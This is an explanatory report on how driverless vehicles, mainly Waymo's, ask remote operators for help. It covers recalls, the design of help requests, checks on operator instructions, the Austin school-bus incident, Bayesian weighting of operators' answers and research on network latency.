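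On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the first concerns eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The last three vehicles therefore entered coned-off lanes after the update. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy.

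The second recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the vehicle had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November.

It is not publicly known whether any of these vehicles asked for help. Claims Journal, Hogan and Waymo's report on the spring incidents do not mention any requests. In many of the entries, the vehicle most likely did not ask because its software detected no problem. A vehicle moving at speed in a closed lane has a plan, is making progress and may have no fault, so it would not set off most of the triggers in the table. Some vehicles may also have asked and driven on before anyone answered. Regulators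 should ask for the request logs to learn which happened, because the first problem calls for better detection and the second for a rule to slow down and wait.

For planned closures, the agent can use information from outside the vehicle. If the road authority's schedule shows a ramp as closed but the vehicle's perception shows it as open, the agent has a reason to ask for help, however high the perception system's confidence score is. Waymo's summer changes included better identification of planned construction zones. Information about planned closures cannot help with a traffic break that the police start on the spot.

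The junction collision suggests another trigger. A vehicle that has stopped for an officer and then loses sight of the officer should stay stopped, and ask for help if the officer does not reappear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a related mistake that Waymo vehicles had made with school buses. They stopped for a bus but moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases the vehicle needed a positive sign that the reason for stopping had ended before moving.

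Sometimes the software registers uncertainty but responds too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), "proceeded at reduced speed" instead of stopping. Slowing down is a sensible first response, but the vehicle should not enter the water until it or an operator has determined that the water is shallow enough to cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept vehicles away from places and weather with a higher risk of such floods, which narrows the ODD but does not change how the vehicle decides when to ask for help.

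### Requests that the vehicle withdraws

Waymo's vehicles may ask for help even when they could proceed alone. They resolve most of their requests themselves before anyone answers, although Waymo's letter does not give an exact percentage.

A vehicle can shorten its wait by asking for help early while it keeps working on the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 vehicles meet an obstacle, 80 of them find a way past within 10 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to answer. If the vehicles try alone for 10 seconds before asking, they send 20 requests, and those 20 vehicles are stuck for 20 seconds each. If all 100 ask immediately, the same 20 are stuck for only 10 seconds each, but the operations centre receives 80 requests that the vehicles later withdraw. Asking immediately saves 200 seconds of standing in traffic, but if an operator has already spent 5 seconds on each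 withdrawn request, it also wastes 400 seconds of staff time. That lost time matters less when operators are free.

The vehicle also has to handle answers to requests it has already withdrawn. At Waymo's median latencies, a withdrawal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an American centre and 250 milliseconds to reach one abroad. Until it arrives, an operator can still send an answer. Each request therefore needs its own number, and the agent should discard any answer to a request that is no longer open.

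Withdrawn requests make the published claims about remote help harder to interpret. Waymo told the senator that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially. That could mean the vehicles handle more situations correctly, or that they have become more confident without becoming more accurate. A withdrawal likewise shows only that the software reached an answer. To measure how often the answer was right, a company could give reviewers the recordings of, say, 1,000 withdrawn requests and compare their choices with the vehicles'. If the vehicles were wrong in 20 cases, p for that group would be about 2%. The company would also need to review a random sample of drives in which the vehicle never asked for help, because those drives contain the mistakes it made with high confidence.

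## Putting the question so that a remote person can answer it

A well-timed request still fails if the operator misreads it. Waymo's staff wait in a general pool for the next vehicle, so the person who gets the question usually hasn't seen how the vehicle got stuck. One of the 14 experts who tried Tener and Lanir's command-based prototype compared joining a session to landing "from nowhere". The on-board agent has to make up for this missing context within seconds, through what it sends and how it words the question.

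### What to send with the question

The agent can begin with a recording of the seconds before the stop. A short replay shows whether a person standing in the road has just waved the previous car through, which a live picture does not. A road sign that explains the situation may also be out of view by the time the vehicle stops. Tener and Lanir's prototype kept signs from the previous stretch of road on the screen.

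The agent should also mark the object in doubt on the video itself. Tener and Lanir put a red circle around the police vehicles that blocked the road in one of their scenarios. Three of their participants thought the video drew so much attention that an operator might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Similarly, eye tracking by Colley and colleagues showed that participants hardly looked at the panel that listed the requests.

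The request should next state the software's conclusion and the reason it needs help. "Obstacle ahead" leaves the operator to guess whether the vehicle cannot identify the object or has identified it and found no legal way round. Tener and Lanir assumed that a vehicle will usually identify why it stopped, and their interface offered commands to match the cause. They kept a second tab with every command for cases where the software gets the cause wrong. If the software cannot determine the cause, it should report that too, because a wrong explanation misdirects the operator.

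The request should list options that the vehicle can carry out. In *Autonomous Vehicle Control System Implementing Teleassistance* (Kroop, Way and Sedgewick, 2018), an Uber patent application, the vehicle works out these options from its map and sensors before it contacts an operator. The operator might then choose whether the vehicle waits, ignores an object, carries out a manoeuvre or takes another route.

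The operator also needs to know what the vehicle will do if nobody answers. A vehicle that has stopped somewhere reasonably safe stays there by default. Silence should never count as approval, because the agent cannot tell whether the operator agrees or has left the desk.

All this information can easily become too much for the operator. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) sorted the contents of more than 60 earlier interfaces into 57 kinds of information. They then asked nine experts which kinds an operator needs at each stage, from the vehicle driving itself to the handover and back. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a study of drone controllers, concludes from earlier research that explanations help people take over, but only if they have time to absorb them. The first screen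 should therefore show what the operator needs to answer the current question, with the rest one click away.

### What the operator sees

The most relevant experiment comes from the German Aerospace Center. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 experienced drivers helped a simulated shuttle turn left at a busy junction after its link to the traffic light had failed. They watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to approve the turn. Each driver did this 24 times, with three camera views, with and without fog, and with and without boxes drawn around the relevant road users.

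The boxes reduced collisions, increased the distance to oncoming vehicles and lowered the participants' mental workload. They helped most in fog, where visibility was 25 metres. A car at 40 km/h covers that distance in about 2.3 seconds, so without the boxes a participant had little warning.

Participants took slightly longer to decide with the boxes than without them. Decision time ran from the moment the shuttle stopped until they approved the turn, so they may have noticed more road users and waited for a better gap. Fog made no significant difference to decision time, even though it caused more collisions. A company therefore cannot assume that its operators will take longer when the picture is poor, or that a quick answer means an easy case.

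The camera view mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared the driver's view with a bird's-eye view and a view from behind and above the vehicle. Decisions were faster with the bird's-eye view than with the view from behind, but the view had no significant overall effect on collisions, workload or situation awareness. The difference in decision speed should be treated with some caution, because the paper's table of camera settings appears to swap those two views. Schrank's (2026) dissertation on this line of research, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, also reports no major effect of alternative views.

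Being able to look around may be more useful than any fixed view. Six of Tener and Lanir's experts asked for a 360-degree view, particularly to the rear. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) found that people reacted faster and more accurately to 360-degree driving videos in a headset than on a screen.

A second study from the German Aerospace Center found no benefit from highlighting. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) showed 114 people online videos of seven situations in which a vehicle had stopped. One group saw boxes around the detected people and vehicles, one saw them coloured in, one saw both and one saw plain video. All four groups averaged between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5 for understanding the system, and neither trust nor awareness differed significantly between them.

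Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Brandt and colleagues' participants watched videos from a single front camera and filled in questionnaires, whereas Schrank and colleagues' participants had to find a gap, often in fog. Highlighting seems to help people spot things that are hard to see, but seems less useful for explaining why a vehicle stopped. Neither experiment tested highlights that left out a pedestrian.

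Operators can also receive signals by touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard came from. Compared with screens alone, the vest raised their rated awareness without adding workload, whether the screens were on or off. A vest could prompt an operator to look left but cannot help them interpret a hand signal.

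All three experiments measured awareness by asking participants to rate their own. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which such ratings tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Schrank and colleagues' result is the strongest of the three because the higher ratings came with fewer collisions.

### Commands, steering and delay

Whether a remote person should give commands or steer depends on the request. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), people controlled a miniature vehicle with a steering wheel, or entered its path and speed separately using a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen. They preferred entering the two separately, although it was slower. But four of Tener and Lanir's 14 experts wanted a wheel and pedals for merging at a busy junction. One explained that a motorcycle might appear and the operator would have to swerve immediately.

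Delay weakens the case for the wheel in that situation. At Waymo's median latencies, a picture and the reply to it spend about 0.3 seconds in transit for an American centre and 0.5 seconds for one abroad. A motorcycle at 40 km/h covers 3.3 or 5.6 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. None of these experiments varied the network delay, and Colley and colleagues deliberately left it out, so the results reflect a better connection than many vehicles have. Delay matters much less for a question whose answer stays valid for several seconds, such as whether an object is a plastic bag, than for one about a gap in traffic.

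### Yes or no, a list, or an open question

A yes-or-no question gets the quickest answer and needs little reading. It works when the software has identified the one fact it is missing, but works badly when a single word has to cover several facts. If the operator answers "no" to "Is the lane closed by road works?", the lane may be open or closed for another reason.

A list of plans gives the operator more choice and still takes little time, as the 4-second approval in the smoking-manhole simulation suggests. Colley and colleagues' participants found suggested paths the easiest, rating their workload at 6.1 out of 20, compared with 8.0 for placing waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. The vehicles also stayed closer to the middle of the lane with suggested paths. The participants averaged 24 years of age and played video games for about 13 hours a week, so they were probably better than most people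 at drawing with a mouse.

A list may not include the right answer. Four of Tener and Lanir's experts were reluctant to use the suggested U-turn at the busy junction because it did not get the vehicle through the traffic and on to its route. A list should therefore include "none of these", so that the operator can tell the agent that they understand the scene and reject every plan.

An open question, such as "What is happening here?", is the slowest form, and the reply may be hard for the software to use. However, it does not require the vehicle to have identified the problem, so it suits cases where the vehicle has no plan or the operator has rejected every plan it offered. A sensible agent starts with the narrowest question that its information supports and moves to a broader one if that fails.

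### How a suggested answer invites agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. An operator who sees a suggestion may look only for evidence that supports it. If the suggestions are usually right, agreeing usually works, which strengthens the habit.

The asking rule from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose the vehicle suggests its own best choice, which is wrong with probability p, and the operator catches a wrong suggestion with probability d. If the operator never rejects a right one, the chance of a wrong choice after help is

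q = p(1 − d).

Substituting this into the rule, L(p − q) > c, gives

Lpd > c.

For the cones on the quiet street, the harm from a mistake (L) was 1,000, the probability of a mistake (p) was 0.02 and the harm from waiting (c) was 5. The vehicle should therefore ask only if the share of wrong suggestions that operators catch (d) exceeds 5 / (1,000 × 0.02) = 0.25. If they catch less than that, their approval would also make the decision look checked when it hardly was.

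There is little direct evidence on how often remote operators catch wrong suggestions. Brandt and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a relaxed attitude to supervising the system. Complacency differed slightly across their four groups overall, but no two groups differed reliably, and the participants made no decisions that could be wrong. A company could measure d by including suggestions it knows are wrong in simulator sessions.

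One remedy is to ask operators what they see before showing them what the vehicle proposes. Agreement between the two is then real evidence. This adds a step, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer could injure someone. When the operator is choosing between two clear routes around a parked van, the software can show the vehicle's suggestion immediately.

Operators are more tempted to agree without checking when they are under time pressure, which can come from a countdown, drivers hooting behind the vehicle or a target for answers per hour. Schrank and colleagues treated longer decision times as worse performance. By that measure, operators did worse with the boxes, although they caused fewer collisions. Companies that track speed should therefore track errors too. The screen can also show how long the vehicle can safely wait, which gives the operator a reason to use that time.

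### Why "I cannot tell" has to be an answer

An operator who cannot make out the scene and can only answer "yes" or "no" will sometimes guess. The agent receives the same answer whether the operator is guessing or certain, so it cannot treat a guess differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator gets 100 requests. In 90 the picture is clear, and 1% of the answers are wrong. In the other 10 the picture is too poor to judge, and half of the guesses are wrong. If the operator can answer only "yes" or "no", about 6 of the 100 answers are wrong (0.9 + 5). If the operator can also answer "I cannot tell", fewer than one is wrong, and 10 requests go unresolved for now.

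German law already assumes this can happen, since a technical supervisor has to enable a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment. The reply should lead to something useful, or operators will learn to avoid it. The agent could send a sharper picture from another camera, pass the request to a second person or keep the vehicle still until a field crew arrives. It should not repeat the same question with the same picture until someone says yes. A company should not count the reply as a failure by the operator, because it often indicates a dirty lens or a weak connection.

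### A person directing traffic

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out. A person in a reflective vest stands in the middle with one arm raised. The agent sends a live front view and the question "Is it safe to proceed?", with buttons for "yes" and "no".

The operator does not know that the lights have failed or whether the person is a police officer, a road worker or someone hailing a taxi. A yes-or-no answer does not specify which way the vehicle will go if it proceeds, or what it should wait for if it stays put.

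A better request opens with "Traffic lights dark. The outlined person may be directing traffic. What are they telling your lane to do?" The possible answers are "stop", "go straight on", "turn right", "they are not directing traffic", "none of these" and "I cannot tell". The table gives the reasons for the changes.

| Change | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| A replay of the last 15 seconds | Mistaking a signal to another lane for one to this vehicle |
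| Side and rear views | Missing a second officer or an approaching ambulance |
| An outline around the person | Judging the wrong person in a crowd |
| The reason for asking ("traffic lights dark") | Looking for a green light that will not come |
| A question about the gesture instead of safety | Making one word cover the signal, the path and the traffic |
| No suggested answer at first | Agreeing with the software's misreading |
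| Separate answers for each direction | Sending the vehicle a way the officer did not intend |
| "None of these" and "I cannot tell" | Forcing a guess or a poor fit |
| A stated default: "The vehicle will stay at the line" | Answering in a hurry for fear of what it will do next |
| Withdrawal of the question if the gesture changes | Answering a signal that the officer has already replaced |

An officer directing traffic may wave one lane through for a few seconds and then stop it, so a remote operator's instruction to "go straight on" can be wrong by the time it arrives. If the vehicle can follow hand signals but was unsure who was giving them, a better question is whether this person is directing traffic. The answer stays true for minutes, so the vehicle can follow each new signal without asking again.

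The operator could also speak to the officer. *You, Me, and the AV*, by Tener, Lanir and Boker, describes this case, in which an operator lets an officer at a failed traffic light know that a human is involved. It suggests that the vehicle could carry the operator's voice or picture, or display a typed message. The paper sets out a research programme and tests none of this, but asking aloud "Do you want this car to go now?" might settle in seconds what the operator cannot tell from the cameras.

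## Checking an instruction before acting on it

Even a well-worded question can get a wrong answer, or a correct one that arrives too late. The on-board agent uses the acceptance check to catch these errors before the vehicle moves. The check catches outdated answers and blocked paths fairly reliably, but it can easily miss a wrong answer about something the vehicle could not determine itself.

### Five tests in order

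The agent can run the check as a short program:

```
on receiving instruction m:
    if the sender may not give this kind of instruction:
        reject m, log it and alert the operations centre
    if m is a stop order:
        begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and finish here
    if the picture behind m is too old:
        reject m and send a new picture
    if the request is closed or the scene has changed:
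        reject m and, if still stuck, send a new request
    if the vehicle cannot carry out m:
        reject m and give the reason
    if the path is not clear from start to end:
        hold m until the path clears or m is too old

    acknowledge m and start
    until the manoeuvre ends:
        if the permission expires, the scene changes
        or the path is no longer clear:
            stop or return to a safe position, then ask again
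    cancel the permission and report the result
```

The test of the path comes last because its result goes out of date fastest.

Once the agent has authenticated the sender cryptographically, the first test is whether that person may give this instruction. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that each account can use only the features its holder has certified for, and that staff have no access to the systems that enforce this. The agent should repeat the test on board, because a fault in the operations centre's software could otherwise give a trainee a specialist's powers. According to Tesla's letter, the vehicle's situation may also restrict what an operator can do. A failed test should trigger an alert, since it suggests a faulty configuration or an intruder.

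The software skips the remaining tests for a stop order. German law does not allow the vehicle to refuse one, and a stop order that arrives a few seconds late is usually still safe to follow.

For the second test, each instruction should include the time stamp of the last frame the operator saw. If the vehicle captured that frame at 10:00:00 and the instruction arrives at 10:00:06, the operator's information is six seconds old. Both times come from the vehicle's clock, so the operator's clock doesn't need to match it. May Mobility says in its letter that its system blocks expired commands, but gives no time limit. The right limit depends on the instruction. "That is a plastic bag" might stay valid for 30 seconds, while "go now" into a gap in traffic might be wrong after one second. At Waymo's median latency to its American centres, sending the picture and the reply takes 0.3 seconds, which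 leaves the operator 0.7 seconds to decide. An operator can't reliably judge a gap that fast, so the vehicle should ask only for permission to turn and choose the gap itself.

The third test checks that the request number is on the list of open requests, then compares the current scene with the one the operator saw. The vehicle should not have moved noticeably, and the object should still be there. The object's number may not be enough to confirm this, because the tracking software can reassign it. If a lorry briefly hides object 41, a cardboard box, and the software then gives that number to a pedestrian, the vehicle could apply the operator's answer about the box to the pedestrian.

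The vehicle may also be unable to do what the operator wants. A suggested path may be too tight for its turning circle, or require reversing when the rear sensors have failed. Tesla says its system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before accepting any command. A rejection should include the reason, because otherwise the operator may send the same instruction again.

The last test has to cover the whole manoeuvre. Suppose an operator approves a 20-metre detour through the oncoming lane, past a parked van, at 3 metres per second. The detour takes 6.7 seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 93 metres. If that car is 80 metres away, the test should fail even though the path is empty now, because the car would arrive before the detour ends. The test should also fail if a bend hides everything beyond 60 metres, because the vehicle cannot confirm that the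 road is clear. In either case the agent can hold the instruction for a few seconds and repeat the test.

### From acknowledgement to expiry

The acknowledgement should distinguish "accepted", "waiting for the path to clear" and "refused". An operator who sees only a stationary vehicle may assume the message got lost and resend it. The agent therefore has to recognise a repeat by its message number. Otherwise, a resent order to move forward two metres could move the vehicle four metres in total.

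The agent keeps testing the scene and the path during the manoeuvre. Waymo says its ADS keeps validating suggestions while it drives and responds if the surroundings change. The agent should also keep checking the fact on which the permission depends. If an operator has reported that a traffic light is green and the camera later shows clearly that it is red, the permission should end, even if nothing is in the way.

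A permission also needs a limit in time or distance, so that approval to cross a solid line for one parked van does not cover the next van down the street. Once the permission expires, the vehicle should not start the manoeuvre. A vehicle already in the oncoming lane should finish passing or pull back, whichever is safer, because stopping there could be the most dangerous response.

### The school bus in Austin

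On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo vehicle with nobody aboard was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus facing west had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

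The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

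The NTSB has not described Waymo's acceptance check, but this answer could have passed all five tests above even though it was false. It answered an open request about a bus that was still there, the vehicle could drive on, and its lane was apparently clear.

The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered "No". Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A short delay is an unlikely cause, because Waymo's connection to an American centre such as Novi normally has a delay of only a fraction of a second, and the arms were still out when the vehicle passed. A frozen picture remains possible. The prompt's wording may have contributed because it combines two questions. An agent would answer "No" if they doubted that they were looking at a school bus or if they thought its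 lights were off.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed its vehicles' earlier mistakes with school buses to software that determined the vehicles were blocking the bus. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing avoiding obstruction over staying stopped for the bus, but it could not correct a false answer from remote staff. In its 3 December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the criteria that either the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a vehicle may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

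NTSB later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Neither Reuters nor Talk1370 mentions a remote answer in the later cases, so the January incident in Austin is evidence of how this failure can happen, but not of how often it does. NTSB may eventually establish how often, though Koopman,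 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and notes that NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

### The red light in San Francisco

Two years earlier, in January 2024, a Waymo vehicle was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when it began to move forward. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the stationary vehicle. There was no collision, and nobody reported an injury.

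This sequence comes from the crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2024), which does not mention a remote operator or explain why the vehicle set off. Koopman's account of a wrong remote command is based on a Forbes article. Official crash reports can therefore omit mistakes by remote operators, so they are a poor basis for counting those mistakes.

The vehicle's collision avoidance detected the moped and stopped the vehicle in time to avoid contact. But it could react only once the vehicle had entered the junction and become a hazard, and the rider fell anyway.

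### What the vehicle can compare an answer with

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. The senator's report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, but how much depends on their wording. Waymo's letter says that the ADS is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe". The agent in Austin suggested no path, so the case does not contradict that sentence. The letter also says that the ADS can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe", which is compatible with Austin if the software did not deem the answer unsafe. Aurora made a broader promise, that its system would not accept a recommendation "if it is not safe to do so". No acceptance check can guarantee this when safety depends on a fact the vehicle does not have.

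A vehicle can check an instruction only against its own information, and it usually asks a question because that information is incomplete. Collision checks therefore catch a blocked path but can miss a misread signal. In May 2026 a driver filmed a Waymo vehicle running a red light in Dallas, and Waymo said the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from one of the turn lanes (Dallas Express, 2026). There is no report that remote staff were involved. But if the vehicle had asked about the light and received a wrong answer, its cameras would have given it little basis for rejecting the answer.

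Waymo argues in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its vehicles drove past stopped buses. Working sensors reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a child who walks out from in front of a bus may be hidden from them until the last moment. This is why the law tells drivers to stop for the bus's signal whether or not they can see a child.

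### Treating an answer as evidence

The vehicle in Austin may still have had some information to weigh against the operator's answer. It had stopped for the bus, so its software presumably gave some probability to the signals being active. The software could replace that estimate with the operator's answer, or it could treat the answer as strong but fallible evidence. Waymo described something like the second approach in 2024, when it wrote that its vehicles do not rely solely on what remote staff tell them, but it did not explain how the software combines their answers with its own estimates.

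Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. Let A mean that the signals are active and N that the operator answers "No". Then

P(A | N) = P(N | A) P(A) / [P(N | A) P(A) + P(N | not A) P(not A)].

Suppose that operators are wrong 2% of the time, whichever answer is right. An operator then says "No" with probability 0.02 if the signals are active and 0.98 if they are not. If the software put the chance of active signals at 70% before it asked, the chance after a "No" is

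0.02 × 0.70 / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.014 / 0.308 ≈ 4.5%.

If the software's estimate was 95%, the same answer leaves

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28%.

An example with 1,000 requests shows why the second result is so high even though operators are right 98% of the time. If the software's estimate is 95% for each request, the signals are active in 950 of them, and operators wrongly answer "No" to 19 of those. The signals are off in the other 50, and operators correctly answer "No" to 49. So 19 of the 68 "No" answers are wrong.

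Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on the possible harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing a bus with active signals carries a loss of 1,000 units and staying put until it leaves carries a loss of 5. Moving is then worthwhile only if the chance of active signals is below 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. Even 4.5% is nine times that limit. A "Yes" doesn't need this check because it keeps the vehicle where it is, so the agent can demand more evidence for an answer that releases the vehicle.

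The 2% error rate may also be too low for difficult requests, because a company that measures errors over all requests will include many easy ones, such as whether a cabin is empty. If operators are wrong 10% of the time about bus signals seen through a poor camera, a "No" lowers the software's estimate from 70% to 21%, or from 95% to 68%.

A serious objection to this method is that overconfident software will reject an operator's correction, even though vehicles request help partly because their perception makes mistakes. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability that a red light printed on an advertisement is real. After the operator correctly answers "No", the probability is still 67%, and the vehicle stays stuck. The method therefore works only if the software's estimates are well calibrated. Engineers who doubt this can cap the estimate, say at 95%, so that a few people who agree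 with each other can always outweigh it.

Some evidence in the scene can also mislead. Four human drivers passed the bus in Austin before the agent replied. Software that treated moving traffic as a sign the road was open would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Koopman mentions a better source, online apps that track school buses. An app that showed a bus on its route at that spot would at least have answered the first half of the question, and its errors would be independent of the camera's.

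### Second opinions and the time they take

When an answer conflicts with the software's estimate, the agent can put the question to a second person. If the two people's errors are independent, another "No" reduces the risk sharply:

| Software's estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
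| 99% | 67% | 4% |

With the limit of 0.5%, two answers are enough at 70% but not quite at 95%.

However, two people who look at the same bad picture are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the picture misleads everyone in 1% of cases, and in the rest each person is wrong 1% of the time. Each person's total error rate is still about 2%, but at a starting estimate of 95%, two "No" answers leave a risk of 17% instead of 0.8%. The second person should therefore not see the first answer, and should get different evidence, such as the view from another camera or a replay long enough to show whether the lights flash.

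If an answer takes 10 seconds, asking a second person only after a "No" adds 10 seconds to those cases. The 1,000 requests above would need 68 extra answers, or about 11 minutes of staff time. If the two people's errors are independent, this would reduce wrongful releases from 19 to about 0.4 on average. Asking two people at once avoids most of the extra wait but needs 2,000 answers instead of 1,068. Asking the second person only after a "No" is therefore better wherever the vehicle can wait.

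Whether a vehicle should wait for a second opinion depends on where it has stopped. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after Waymo vehicles stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during the San Francisco power cut, distinguishes a system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help from one that simply pauses. For a vehicle paused in a fast lane, another 10 seconds could be more dangerous than a small chance of a wrong answer, so it should first move somewhere safer if it can. At the school bus in Austin, the law already required the Waymo to wait, so getting a second opinion would have done almost no harm. If the second person had also been unsure, the vehicle could have stayed until the bus's stop arms folded in.

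## Handling a slow or lost connection

The on-board agent can get a second opinion from a remote operator only while it has a connection. Mobile connections slow down and drop out, often without warning. The agent therefore needs rules for how much delay to accept, when to treat the operator as unreachable, and how to stop the vehicle without help.

### The delays that companies report

Senator Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures:

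| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

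The figures are hard to compare because the companies may not measure the same thing. Waymo counts only the time a piece of information takes to travel. Motional's figure is almost four times as high towards the operator as towards the vehicle, possibly because it includes the time needed to encode and display video. Waymo's figure is also a median, so half of its messages to American centres take longer than 150 ms, and the company has not published how much longer.

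### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

The senator's report warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Its source is *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study in which 28 participants drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. According to a summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 150 ms made no significant difference. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse in complex tasks, such as one with pylons, but often coped in simple or slow ones.

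The study therefore found that driving was worse at 300 ms, but it did not show that 300 ms is dangerous. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019), published three months earlier, had called 300 ms "tolerable" based on a user study, but set 250 ms as the maximum.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a simulator. Their equipment already took about 413 ms to show the effect of a steering movement on the screen, and they added 100 or 300 ms to that. With 300 ms added, the crash rate was 2.3 times as high as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants also corrected their steering more often with the longer delay. Because the total delay was always above 300 ms, the test cannot show whether driving gets worse at that point, nor does it show that longer delays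 are safe. With 100 ms added and a poor picture, participants crashed about once in every four drives, although each drive contained many staged hazards.

Other tests found that the decline starts at slightly shorter delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 ms. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a much sharper limit from 180 simulated runs, in which lane keeping was reliable up to a picture delay of 150 ms and collapsed beyond 225 ms. However, an automatic controller steered in those runs, and a person might anticipate a bend that such a controller only reacts to.

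*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu et al., 2024) cites an earlier estimate that operators can adapt to delays below 300 ms, struggle between 300 and 500 ms even at low speed, and can hardly control a vehicle above 700 ms. But *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) considers the system in its trial safe below 20 km/h, even though the steering response took up to 750 ms.

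The evidence on variable delays is also mixed. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which operators coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. In the 2019 simulator study, variable delays did not consistently make driving worse.

These tests suggest that remote driving often starts to get worse at delays of around 200 to 300 ms, but none establishes a single safe limit. Speed matters a great deal, because in 300 ms a vehicle covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h), Tesla's cap for direct control.

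### Why a waiting car can tolerate more delay

A remote driver steers by making a correction, watching the result and correcting again. If the result appears late, the driver may keep turning the wheel after the vehicle has responded, and so overshoot. A person advising a stopped car avoids this problem because they send only one answer, and the car does not move while it waits.

The network also accounts for little of the wait. If a Waymo operator abroad needs 10 seconds to read the scene and reply, moving the job to an American centre would shorten the wait only from about 10.5 to 10.3 seconds at the median latencies. The senator's concern about latency from overseas centres therefore matters little for a request like this. According to the senator's own report, no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

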